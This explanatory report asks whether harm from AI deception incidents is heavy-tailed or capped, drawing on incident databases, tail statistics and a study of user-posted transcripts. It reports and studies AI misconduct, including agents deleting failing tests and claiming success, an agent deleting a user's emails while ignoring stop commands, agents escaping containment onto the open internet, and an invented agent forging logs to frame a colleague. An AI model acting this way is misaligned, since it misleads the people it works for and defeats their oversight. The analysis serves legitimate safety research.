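# The severity of observed AI deception incidents: heavy-tailed or bounded?

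## What an AI deception incident is and how its severity is measured

AI systems sometimes leave people believing false things. For example, a chatbot tells a user that it has saved a document when it has not, or a coding assistant reports that a program works after the program has failed. Researchers, AI companies and journalists have collected many such cases. Most did little damage, such as some lost work or an afternoon spent checking, but a few did much more.

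People interpret that record in two ways. Some think the harms are small because an AI system can only damage what its operator lets it access, so future cases will mostly resemble past ones and none will be enormous. Others think small cases are just the most common, and that a few very large events, most of them still to come, will cause most of the harm. If harm has a ceiling, a company can budget for AI deception by averaging its past losses, but otherwise that average may be far too low because it leaves out the rare events that matter most.

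Choosing between these readings requires some agreement on what to count and how to size it, and at present there isn't much.

### What counts as an incident

AI deception means that an AI system causes a person or another system to believe something false, in service of some end. An honest error is not deception, however confident it is. In a 2024 survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues similarly define deception as systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) treats that survey as a baseline. Deception does not require an outright lie, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also counts strategic omissions and statements that are true but misleading. For example, an agent that deletes the three tests its program failed and then reports that all remaining tests pass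 is being deceptive, even though its report is true.

An AI agent is a model with tools (files, code, online accounts, a web browser) that takes actions over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents matter for severity because they can do harm directly, for example by deleting data and then misreporting what happened, while a chatbot's deception does harm only through what its reader does next.

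An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. Organisations differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have led to harm but did not. Many governments draw on the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for events with actual harm and classifies near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes both.

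Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, and found that most of the triggers require confirmed harm. One exception in SB 53 covers deception. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if this causes no harm. The rule applies only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

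A record that excludes near misses would leave out much of the deceptive behaviour, because people often discover a deception before it causes harm. But including near misses adds many events of little or no harm, so two catalogues of the same year can look quite different only because they treat near misses differently.

A bigger source of confusion is that reports of "AI incidents" mix three kinds of event:

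- An AI system deceives someone, as when an agent invents test results.
- An AI system makes a destructive mistake, as when an agent misreads an instruction and wipes the wrong disk.
- A person uses an AI system to deceive other people, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write fake letters from a bank.

The OECD definition covers all of these, since it includes malfunctions and extends "use" to intentional misuse. That scope suits a regulator who cares about harm from any cause, but it is too broad for measuring how bad AI deception gets. Shkolnikov points out that the deceptive aim in the fraudster's case belongs to the human, unless the model itself selects the misleading behaviour for its expected effect. A large fraud carried out with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a deceiving AI system does.

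Mistakes are harder to separate from deception because the two often occur in the same event. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction, wipes a database, and then falsely tells the owner that the backups are intact. The mistake destroyed the data, and the deception added whatever harm came from the delay, which could be nothing or the loss of the last chance to recover the data. Counting the whole loss as harm from deception would overstate the deception's severity, but reported totals rarely separate the two.

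### Deception or error

Researchers disagree about whether a single event shows deception even when they have a complete transcript, partly because they define deception differently. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether deception must be intentional or whether causing a false belief can be enough, according to the review in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). AI researchers are divided on the same point. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by effects rather than intentions, so that a system deceives when its signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system.

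The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set out the case for doubt in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those projects produced anecdotes such as that of the chimpanzee Washoe, who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without knowing it.

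Summerfield and colleagues find the same habits in work on AI. In one much-repeated story, the model GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In a study of models that cheat at chess, the definition of a "hack" included merely unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues hold that a system deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. They want researchers to use the word "deception" sparingly when an experiment cannot establish this.

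A thought experiment by Shkolnikov illustrates the difficulty. A program writes one sentence based on two coin flips. One coin decides whether the program will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time, the sentence describes a trade and a concealment. This looks exactly like deceit, but the program did not choose the false report for its effect on anyone. To tell such a program from a real deceiver, one has to compare how often different kinds of falsehood occur. Denying a real trade protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing, and coin flips produce both errors equally often. If a system's false reports occur mostly where there is something to gain, that gain is probably part of the explanation. Shkolnikov ran similar experiments on two families of openly downloadable models, with mixed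 results. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism that people had proposed for it, but there was also direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a false answer.

Deception also comes in degrees. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, describe levels of deception drawn from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape and cannot stop. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden may simply have learned that whining works. A poker player bluffs to change an opponent's beliefs. One way to test whether the dog is more like the insect or the player is to see if it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think that assigning a language model to one of these levels requires claims about its beliefs and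 goals, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles those claims.

One can still judge visible actions without settling intent. Smith and colleagues allow that developers can measure and correct the lower levels of deception by behaviour alone, though they worry about strategic deceivers that would adapt to the measurement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* takes this behavioural approach to "apparent success-seeking", in which a coding agent creates a false impression of success. A reader of the log can check that the tests failed and that the agent reported a pass. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study of transcripts that users posted online, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that doubts about whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real processing do less to weaken evidence from observable actions. Shkolnikov, though sceptical about mechanisms,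 concedes that deceptive behaviour can do harm without proven intent.

This reply seems right for measuring harm. An owner who erases a disk because an agent falsely reported a finished backup has lost the data, whatever was going on inside the model. The reply is less convincing for forecasting. If false reports are mostly errors, better models should make fewer of them, whereas a more capable strategic deceiver should be harder to catch. Events from ordinary use are less open to the critics' complaint about contrived laboratory scenarios, which made up much of the evidence in mid-2025, but more open to their complaint about anecdotes, since an incident is an anecdote almost by definition.

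A reasonable working rule is to call an event deception when the system had the true information, its report contradicted or hid that information, and the falsehood helped it complete the task or appear to. The coin-flipping program would still sometimes meet these conditions, so claims about single cases should be hedged. The UK institute did this in August 2026, when it reported that agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. It called the actions "potentially deceptive", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

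### Harm severity and behavioural severity

Harm severity is how much damage an incident did, in money, data, time or injury. Money is the most convenient unit because losses can be added together, and a loss of $200,000 is twice a loss of $100,000. Lost data is harder to measure, because the same deletion can take an hour to repair with a good backup or destroy years of work without one.

Most reports give no figure for harm, and the standard form does not require one. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) provides a template, drawn up for the OECD, in which the field for quantities (economic losses, deaths, injuries, people affected) is optional. Reporters must instead choose one of five labels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. These labels form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no fixed distance between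 levels. If the labels are read as a ranking, a near miss that could have killed someone ranks below an event that did minor damage to property.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) defend ordinal scales on the ground that exact scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They cite earlier research in which curators of the AI Incident Database gave the same incident different severity ratings because the facts were incomplete. This is fair, and a ranking may be enough to decide which kind of harm to tackle first. But it is poorly suited to measuring how large the largest harms get, because it doesn't specify how many level 3 events equal one at level 5. The top level also has no upper limit. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage, for example, is one billion dollars, so losses of two billion and two hundred billion fall in the same category.

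Raters must also decide whether to score the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred. Gomez and colleagues used a scale on which level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic to assess a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. The resulting harm rated a 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the vulnerability. They also found that harms such as psychological distress can reach level 3 in several categories at once, with no rule for adding them up.

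Behavioural severity is how far the system overstepped and how well it hid this, regardless of the damage. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, grades overreach and deception separately, by how much oversight it would take to catch them.

An invented case shows how much the severity of an agent's behaviour can differ from the severity of the harm it causes. An office manager asks an agent to correct the spelling in a folder of documents but to leave one file, the lunch rota, alone. The agent changes a comma in the rota. It then resets the file's timestamp, rewrites the activity log so that the edit appears under a colleague's name, and delivers a summary that is accurate about every other document. The only harm to the file is a changed comma, but the behaviour is about as bad as an agent's behaviour in a folder of documents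 can be, since it includes forging evidence and framing a colleague, and an ordinary check would miss it. If the protected file instead held the bank details the company uses to pay its suppliers, and the agent changed one digit and concealed it in the same way, the company could lose a month of payments.

A record of increasingly skilful concealment does not show that harm is growing, and a crude lie that any check would have exposed may cause a large loss. Skill and harm are probably connected, because hidden damage has longer to accumulate. Evidence is needed to determine how strong the connection is, but a severity scale that combines the two into one number assumes its strength in advance.

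### Granted and reachable access

The comma and the lost payments differ in what the agent could touch. Granted access is what the operator meant the agent to be able to touch, which in the office was the folder minus the rota. Reachable access is everything the agent can in fact touch. It included the rota, because the manager only asked the agent to leave it alone and nothing on the computer enforced that. It may also include things the manager never granted, such as a saved password for the company's cloud storage, a shared drive with the wrong settings, or a colleague who approves any request that sounds plausible.

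The gap exists in practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes an agent's use of resources it was not meant to have among its examples of overreach. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke through the boundaries meant to hold them and acted against real systems without anyone specifically authorising it.

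Deception is one way for an agent to cross this gap. An agent that tricks the colleague into sharing a password widens its own reach. The claim that permissions limit the harm can therefore mean two things. If it refers to granted access, an operator can look up the limit in the settings, but an agent may be able to get past it. If it refers to reachable access, the limit does hold, but it depends on which passwords are exposed and which colleagues can be persuaded, and the operator may not learn where it lies until an agent has gone beyond what anyone intended.

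## Thin-tailed, heavy-tailed and bounded distributions

An agent can only reach a finite amount of money and data, so the harm from any one incident has a maximum. The average loss depends on both this maximum and how incidents are distributed below it, so two agents with the same maximum can cause very different losses over a year.

### Survival functions

Let S be the harm from an incident, in dollars. The survival function P(S > s) is the chance that an incident costs more than s. It starts at 1 for the smallest possible loss and falls as s grows. The tail is the far end of this curve, which falls faster for thin-tailed distributions than for heavy-tailed ones.

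Suppose that no recorded incident costs less than $1,000 and that half cost more than $4,000. Many curves fit those two facts, including these:

- Under an exponential distribution, every further $3,000 of loss halves the chance.
- Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss above the minimum follows a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 2).
- Under a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law, every fourfold increase in the loss halves the chance.

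| Chance that an incident exceeds | $10,000 (10 times the minimum) | $100,000 (100 times) | $1 million (1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12.5% | about 1 in 9 billion | less than 1 in 10^100 |
| Lognormal | 29% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Pareto | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |

The three curves are still within a factor of three of each other at ten times the minimum severity. At a thousand times the minimum, an event that occurs about once in 30 incidents under the Pareto is practically impossible under the exponential.

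A thin tail falls at least as fast as an exponential, and a heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the lognormal and the Pareto are both heavy-tailed. The type of tail affects how large totals arise. If two incidents together cost $1 million, one of them probably cost nearly all of it under a Pareto distribution, whereas every split is equally likely under an exponential distribution.

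Heavy-tailed distributions can be hard to tell apart. With a standard deviation of 3 instead of 2, the lognormal gives 36%, 12% and 2.6%, close to the Pareto's figures. The two differ clearly only at larger amounts. At $1 billion, the Pareto gives 1 in 1,000 and this lognormal about 1 in 90,000. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) found that a lognormal and a capped Pareto fitted the sizes of thefts of personal records by hackers in the United States equally well.

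### The tail exponent and the mean

For a Pareto distribution with minimum m, the survival function is

P(S > s) = (m/s)^α

where α is the tail exponent. Making the loss ten times larger divides its chance by 10^α, which is 100 when α is 2, 10 when α is 1, and about 3 when α is 0.5 (the value in the table). A smaller α means a heavier tail.

Dividing losses into tenfold bands ($1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, and so on) shows how α affects the mean. If α is 2, each band holds a hundredth as many incidents as the one before, but they are ten times as large, so the band adds a tenth as much to the mean. These contributions shrink fast enough for the mean to be finite. If α is 1, each band holds a tenth as many incidents as the one before, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. If α is 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one before. The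 mean is αm/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less.

Any actual list of incidents has a finite average loss, even if the distribution it comes from has an infinite mean. According to the review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, sample averages from such a distribution fluctuate widely. They may be small most times but must occasionally be huge. (The review uses the exponent of the density, which is α + 1, so its threshold for an infinite mean is 2 rather than 1.) *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) gives a rule of thumb that, for α below 1, the largest event is about (1 − α)/α times the sum of all the others. At α = 0.5, the largest incident would cost about as much as all the others combined.

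The average of observed losses can be unreliable even when the mean is finite. The variance, which measures how widely losses scatter around the mean, is finite only if α exceeds 2, as *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) notes. When α is between 1 and 2, the average converges to the mean, but slowly.

Insurance works least well when losses have an infinite mean. Insurers usually reduce their risk by pooling many policies, and regulators may set reserves by "expected shortfall", the average loss across the worst cases. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews how the usual reasoning about pooling fails for such losses, and warns that the expected shortfall may also be infinite, in which case no insurer could hold the required reserve.

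### The generalised Pareto distribution

An analyst who cares about rare large losses does not need a formula for all the small ones. A common method is to choose a high threshold u, discard everything below it, and study only the excess y by which the remaining losses exceed u. A theorem due to Pickands, Balkema and de Haan states that for a large class of distributions these excesses approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

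P(S − u > y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β is a scale in dollars and ξ (xi) is the shape parameter. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), the exponential.

With a threshold of $10,000 and a scale of $20,000, how likely is a loss above the threshold to exceed $100,000?

- If ξ is −0.5, it cannot happen. A negative shape parameter puts a cap at u − β/ξ, which in this case is $50,000.
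- If ξ is 0, the chance is about 1%, and the chance of exceeding $1 million is negligible.
- If ξ is 2, the chance is 32%, and the chance of exceeding $1 million is 10%.

When ξ is positive, it equals 1/α, so the last case is again the Pareto with α = 0.5. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A ξ of zero does not rule out a heavy tail, because the lognormal is heavy-tailed and its ξ approaches zero as the threshold rises. At thresholds that real data can reach, however, a fit to lognormal data will usually give a positive ξ.

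Harm can be both bounded and heavy-tailed, so fitting the curve to losses from AI deception and checking the sign of ξ may not settle the dispute over which it is.

### A heavy tail that ends at a cap

By the strict definition, every capped distribution is thin-tailed, because its survival function is zero beyond the cap and zero is below any exponential. Harm on a finite planet is always capped, so this definition classifies every kind of harm as thin-tailed. That isn't useful, because it puts a loss capped at $5,000 in the same class as one capped at the value of the world economy. It is more useful to measure how fast the tail falls before the cap.

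Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, study heavy-tailed quantities with a maximum H so large that values near it almost never occur. The largest observed value, M, is much smaller than H. The real tail is almost identical to an uncapped tail up to M, and the two differ noticeably only near H. An analyst who ignores H may therefore estimate α below 1 and conclude that the mean is infinite, which is impossible for a bounded quantity. Using the sample average instead doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out values between M and H, which may account for much of the expected harm.

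Their remedy is to stretch the scale with the function

φ(y) = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the minimum. This leaves ordinary values almost unchanged and sends H to infinity. They fit a heavy tail to the stretched values, which really have no upper limit, and then convert the result back. This gives what they call the "shadow mean", an average that includes the part of the tail that no event has reached yet.

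War deaths show how much this can matter. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) analyzed 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, with death tolls rescaled to today's population. They estimated ξ at about 1.6, so the mean looks infinite. But a war can't kill more people than are alive, so they capped deaths at 7.2 billion. No recorded conflict killed more than 19% of the people then living, so the data alone don't reveal this cap. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million.

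Raising the cap, H, to 9 billion moved the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, and they conclude that errors in H matter little as long as its order of magnitude is right. A census meets that condition for wars, but there is no similar count of what an agent can access, and an operator who overlooks one saved password may misjudge the cap by a factor of a thousand.

That operator will not discover the error from the data. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) write in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that when the cap is very remote, "no model will be able to see the difference" between a tail that ends and one that doesn't. They therefore want analysts to reason about the cap before fitting a model. The 72 outbreaks in their study had a median death toll of 76,000 and a mean of 4.9 million.

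Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues (2014), in *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions*, show that the ξ of a Pareto distribution with a cap depends on how far into the tail one looks. Well below the cap, the distribution behaves like an ordinary power law and ξ is 1/α, while close to the cap it behaves like any other bounded quantity and ξ is −1. So a positive estimate of ξ does not rule out a cap, and proof of a cap does not rule out a heavy tail below it.

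### A worked example

Suppose that losses follow a Pareto with a minimum m of $1,000 and α = 0.5, but that the distribution ends at a cap H. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, give the survival function of such a "truncated" Pareto, which for this α is

P(S > s) = (√(m/s) − √(m/H)) / (1 − √(m/H))

The median is the loss at which this equals one half. Solving for s gives

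median = 4m / (1 + √(m/H))²

The cap H affects the median only through √(m/H), which is small when H is far above the minimum m, so raising the cap further leaves the median just under $4,000.

The mean behaves differently. The general formula, which Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette use for data breaches, is

mean = α/(α − 1) × (m^(1−α) − H^(1−α)) / (m^(−α) − H^(−α))

With α = 0.5, the first factor is −1 and the fraction reduces to −√(mH), so the mean is exactly √(mH), where m is the minimum and H is the cap.

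| | Cap of $1 million | Cap of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | about $3,760 | about $3,990 |
| Loss that 1 in 10 incidents exceeds | about $60,600 | about $98,200 |
| Loss that 1 in 100 incidents exceeds | about $586,000 | about $8.3 million |
| Mean loss | about $31,600 | $1 million |

The typical incident is nearly the same in both columns, with medians $230 apart, but the average is about 32 times higher in the second. Someone who had handled only a few of these incidents would have no reason to suspect that the cap had changed, and a company that budgeted from its usual experience would set aside too little by a factor of about 32.

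With the billion-dollar cap, about 3% of incidents cost more than $1 million, and these cause 97% of the total harm. A record of 20 incidents has a 54% chance of containing none of them. When that happens, the 20 losses follow the same distribution as losses under the million-dollar cap, so no analysis of the losses alone could tell the two caps apart.

Truncation may be an unrealistic way to cap the losses in this example. It removes every event that would have exceeded the cap and spreads the probability of those events over the smaller ones. When an agent keeps deleting files until none are left, the event instead stops at the cap and costs the full amount. Taleb and Cirillo list this "absorbing" cap as an alternative to truncation, and it is probably the better model of an agent that runs out of things to damage. The mean then becomes 2√(mH) − m, or about $62,000 with the lower cap and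 $2 million with the higher one. These means are roughly double those under truncation, but the ratio between them is still about 32. The median is $4,000 with either cap.

The choice of α matters much more. The mean of a truncated Pareto with the same $1,000 minimum responds to the cap as follows:

| Tail exponent | Mean with a cap of $1 million | Mean with a cap of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | about $2,000 | about $2,000 |
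| α = 1 | about $6,900 | about $13,800 |
| α = 0.5 | about $31,600 | $1 million |

If the tail falls quickly, the cap H hardly affects the average loss, because almost no losses reach it. If α is below 1, the mean grows roughly as H^(1−α), so knowing α without the cap is not enough to calculate the average loss. Giving an agent access to a thousand times more money could therefore barely change the average loss or greatly increase it, depending on α, which is unrelated to the agent's permissions.

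### When the cap moves

The sizes of personal data breaches are a real example of a heavy-tailed distribution with a cap. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from January 2007 to April 2015. They found strong evidence of a maximum size of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half over the next five years. Below that maximum, the tail was extremely heavy and getting heavier, with α falling from 0.57 to 0.37. They warned that their method could not detect a kind of event that had not happened yet, and noted that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users.

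The warning was justified, because the data for the 2019 follow-up by Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, which ran to September 2017, included a breach of 3 billion records, fifteen times the estimated cap of 200 million. Either the cap had risen or the first estimate was too low, and an insurer who had relied on that estimate would have been ruined in both cases. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette reason that the largest existing store of data sets the maximum, so the maximum should keep rising as companies build larger stores. They modelled the second half of 2018 with a cap of 10 billion records, up from 1 billion for a period about five years earlier, and with a slightly heavier tail and more frequent attacks. The expected half-yearly total rose from about 190 million records to 1.6 billion, and the higher cap alone accounts for roughly a factor of four in that increase.

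The breach studies could make these estimates because they had hundreds of events, each measured in the same unit. Even then, the estimate of the tail depends on what the analyst assumes about the cap. For deaths in large earthquakes, Beirlant and colleagues report an α of 0.43 if the fit allows for a cap and 0.90 if it does not. Records of AI deception are much sparser, so it is more important to distinguish between the claims people make about them.

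The claim that permissions limit the harm is about the cap, and it can be true even if the tail below the cap is heavy enough for a few incidents to account for most of the total harm. The claim that autonomy makes the worst cases worse could mean that the cap is rising, that α is falling (for instance because hidden errors spread before anyone detects them), or both. Harm need not be unlimited in any of these cases. Assessing the severity of AI deception therefore requires evidence about how fast the tail falls, where the cap lies, and whether either is changing.

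## Severity in incident databases and in transcripts posted by users

The largest public collections of AI incidents are drawn from news reports, and a newer one is drawn from screenshots that people post on the social network X. Most of the recorded harms in both are small. It is harder to tell whether the few large ones form a heavy tail, because most entries in the news-based collections don't involve AI deception, and few entries in any collection include a figure for the damage.

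### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and from experts, and its editors file all coverage of an event under one number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 by theme. The two largest groups are scams that used fake images, video or voices, with 22 entries, and political misinformation, with 16. Only seven entries concern failures of AI agents and similar software. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 entries from May to July, including 27 scams, 25 influence operations and 11 entries on agents, hacking and related misuse. Over the six months, about 7% of new entries fell into the groups where one would look for deceptive agents, and those groups also include ordinary accidents and crimes.

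These proportions partly reflect what the editors chose to look for. After reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press and added a cluster of Kosovan entries. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A run of severe agent incidents could appear in the database in the same way.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 17,629 entries in September 2026, because software compiles it automatically from news stories. The software labels each entry as an incident or a hazard and lists the types of harm, but the entries show no severity level. The entries for three days in September include a battle between two naval drones, the closure of 12 deepfake pornography sites and a prediction by the head of an AI company. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises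 Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry from August, covers more than 300 cases of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping control. An entry may stand for one event, several hundred events or none, so counting entries cannot show how severity is distributed.

### The MIT tracker and its ratings

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database (Mylius 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The model first summarises an incident from its reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The ratings cover ten kinds of harm. Five are material: injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights, unequal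 treatment of different groups, harm to democratic norms, and abusive or malicious content.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), though the data also contain zeros. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) give the most detailed account of the tracker's ratings in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, which analyses the 1,498 incidents in the export of 10 June 2026. For every kind of harm, each incident has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the description.

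Few of these incidents involve deception by an AI system. The largest category, with 567 incidents (38%), is "malicious actors", and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that the vast majority of those are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. In these cases, a person deceives others by using AI to fake a face or voice. The initiative also found that fraud's share of the database rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The category AI failures and limitations, where most deceptive agents would belong, has 314 incidents, but it also includes events such as a robot injuring warehouse workers.

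Including the frauds would badly distort an estimate of the tail. Their losses depend on the victims' savings and the size of the criminal networks, which have little to do with what an AI agent can access or how it behaves when nobody has told it to lie. In Atherton's second roundup, a man in India lost about $2,000 to a caller with a cloned voice, a pensioner in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, and scam networks that used one AI platform had links to $75 million in proceeds. These amounts span more than four orders of magnitude, so they look heavy-tailed.

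The same problem affects trends. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number of reported incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories at once almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Malicious actors account for a growing share of those incidents, so the rise may reflect fraud by people more than deception by AI systems.

### Concentration and the top of the scale

For direct financial harm, the June export has 1,166 incidents (about 78%) at level 1, negligible, and ten (0.7%) at level 5, catastrophic. The other 322 are at the remaining levels. Because the levels have no fixed size in dollars, the counts alone are not enough to determine whether the ten catastrophic incidents matter more than the 1,166 negligible ones.

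Suppose that a level 1 loss averages $1,000. If each level is ten times worse than the one below, the ten incidents at level 5 cost $100 million, and the 1,166 at level 1 cost about $1.2 million. If each level is only twice as bad as the one below, the ten level 5 incidents cost $160,000, and the many small losses make up most of the total. The ratings alone therefore don't establish whether a few incidents cause nearly all the harm or very little of it.

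Giudici and colleagues report that environmental harm is the most "concentrated" of the ten kinds of harm, followed by harm to infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy. They measure concentration with a version of the Gini index, which economists use to describe inequality. The index is zero when everyone has the same share of a total and approaches one when a single person has everything. Applied to losses in dollars, it would describe how unequally incidents contribute to the harm. A high value could then suggest a heavy tail, since in a heavy-tailed distribution a few incidents account for most of the total.

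But Giudici and colleagues apply it to the number of incidents at each level from 1 to 5, combining the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. The result is high whenever most incidents share a level. The index would be 0.462 if every rating were 1, and also if every rating were 5. Environmental harm gets 0.461 because the incidents caused almost none. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that only one incident has a direct environmental rating above negligible.

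A comparison with the average rating makes this clearer. Giudici and colleagues also calculate an ordinal severity score, the area under a curve of severity rank against the cumulative share of incidents. With six levels, the score equals (2 × average level + 1)/12, so one can convert it back into an average. (They chose the score to avoid assuming equal distances between levels, but averaging the level numbers assumes exactly that.)

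| Kind of harm | Average direct level | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.461 |

Ranking the ten categories by concentration reverses their ranking by average severity, except that two adjacent categories in the middle are swapped. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high concentration index does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the categories with the highest index may warrant closer examination. One of these, environmental harm, contains only one incident.

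Even a Gini index of actual dollar losses would not show whether their distribution is heavy-tailed. A Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, has an index of 1/(2α − 1) when α is above 1, so its index is 0.5 when α is 1.5. An exponential distribution that starts at zero also has an index of 0.5, but it is thin-tailed.

The tracker's severity scale also ends at 5, so its ratings are bounded however large the harms at level 5 are. The update note *Incident Tracker* (2025) records that the scale changed in June 2025. The change lowered the maximum rating from 10 to 5 for reasons unrelated to any incident.

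Rating errors matter most at the top of the severity scale, because so few incidents are there. In Mylius's early spot checks, the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Just ten such errors could empty the top financial level or double it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now describes the model's agreement with experts as comparable to the agreement between two experts, but cautions that a systematic validation study is not complete.

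Human raters have not resolved the question either. In *CSETv0*, an older set of ratings in the AI Incident Database, two annotators independently classified the overall harm of every incident. They judged 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe. The severity of another 16, about one in six, was unclear. Each severity level has 41% to 63% as many incidents as the level below it, a much slower decline than the tracker's financial ratings suggest. The two sets cover different incidents and use different definitions, so comparing them cannot show whether severity has changed.

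### Transcripts posted on X

The study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues comes closer to the subject, because they looked specifically for AI systems that had deceived or disobeyed people in ordinary use. They argue that databases built on news favour events that are novel, emotive or deadly and miss technical ones, and they found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. They used X because many professional users of AI post there, often with a screenshot of the conversation. They worked in four stages:

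1. They searched for posts that named an AI system, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. This left 183,420, or about 5%.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts reached 5, the lowest score that counts as credible evidence.
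4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and a review of the larger groups corrected its mistakes. This left 698 incidents.

The last stage matters for severity because a dramatic event attracts many posts. One group contained 112 posts about the same event, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. The software also wrongly merged six unrelated cases of Claude deleting users' data, which the review separated again.

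The scoring seems fairly consistent. Two human experts scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This suggests that the model applied the rubric much as people would, but it isn't evidence that the screenshots were genuine.

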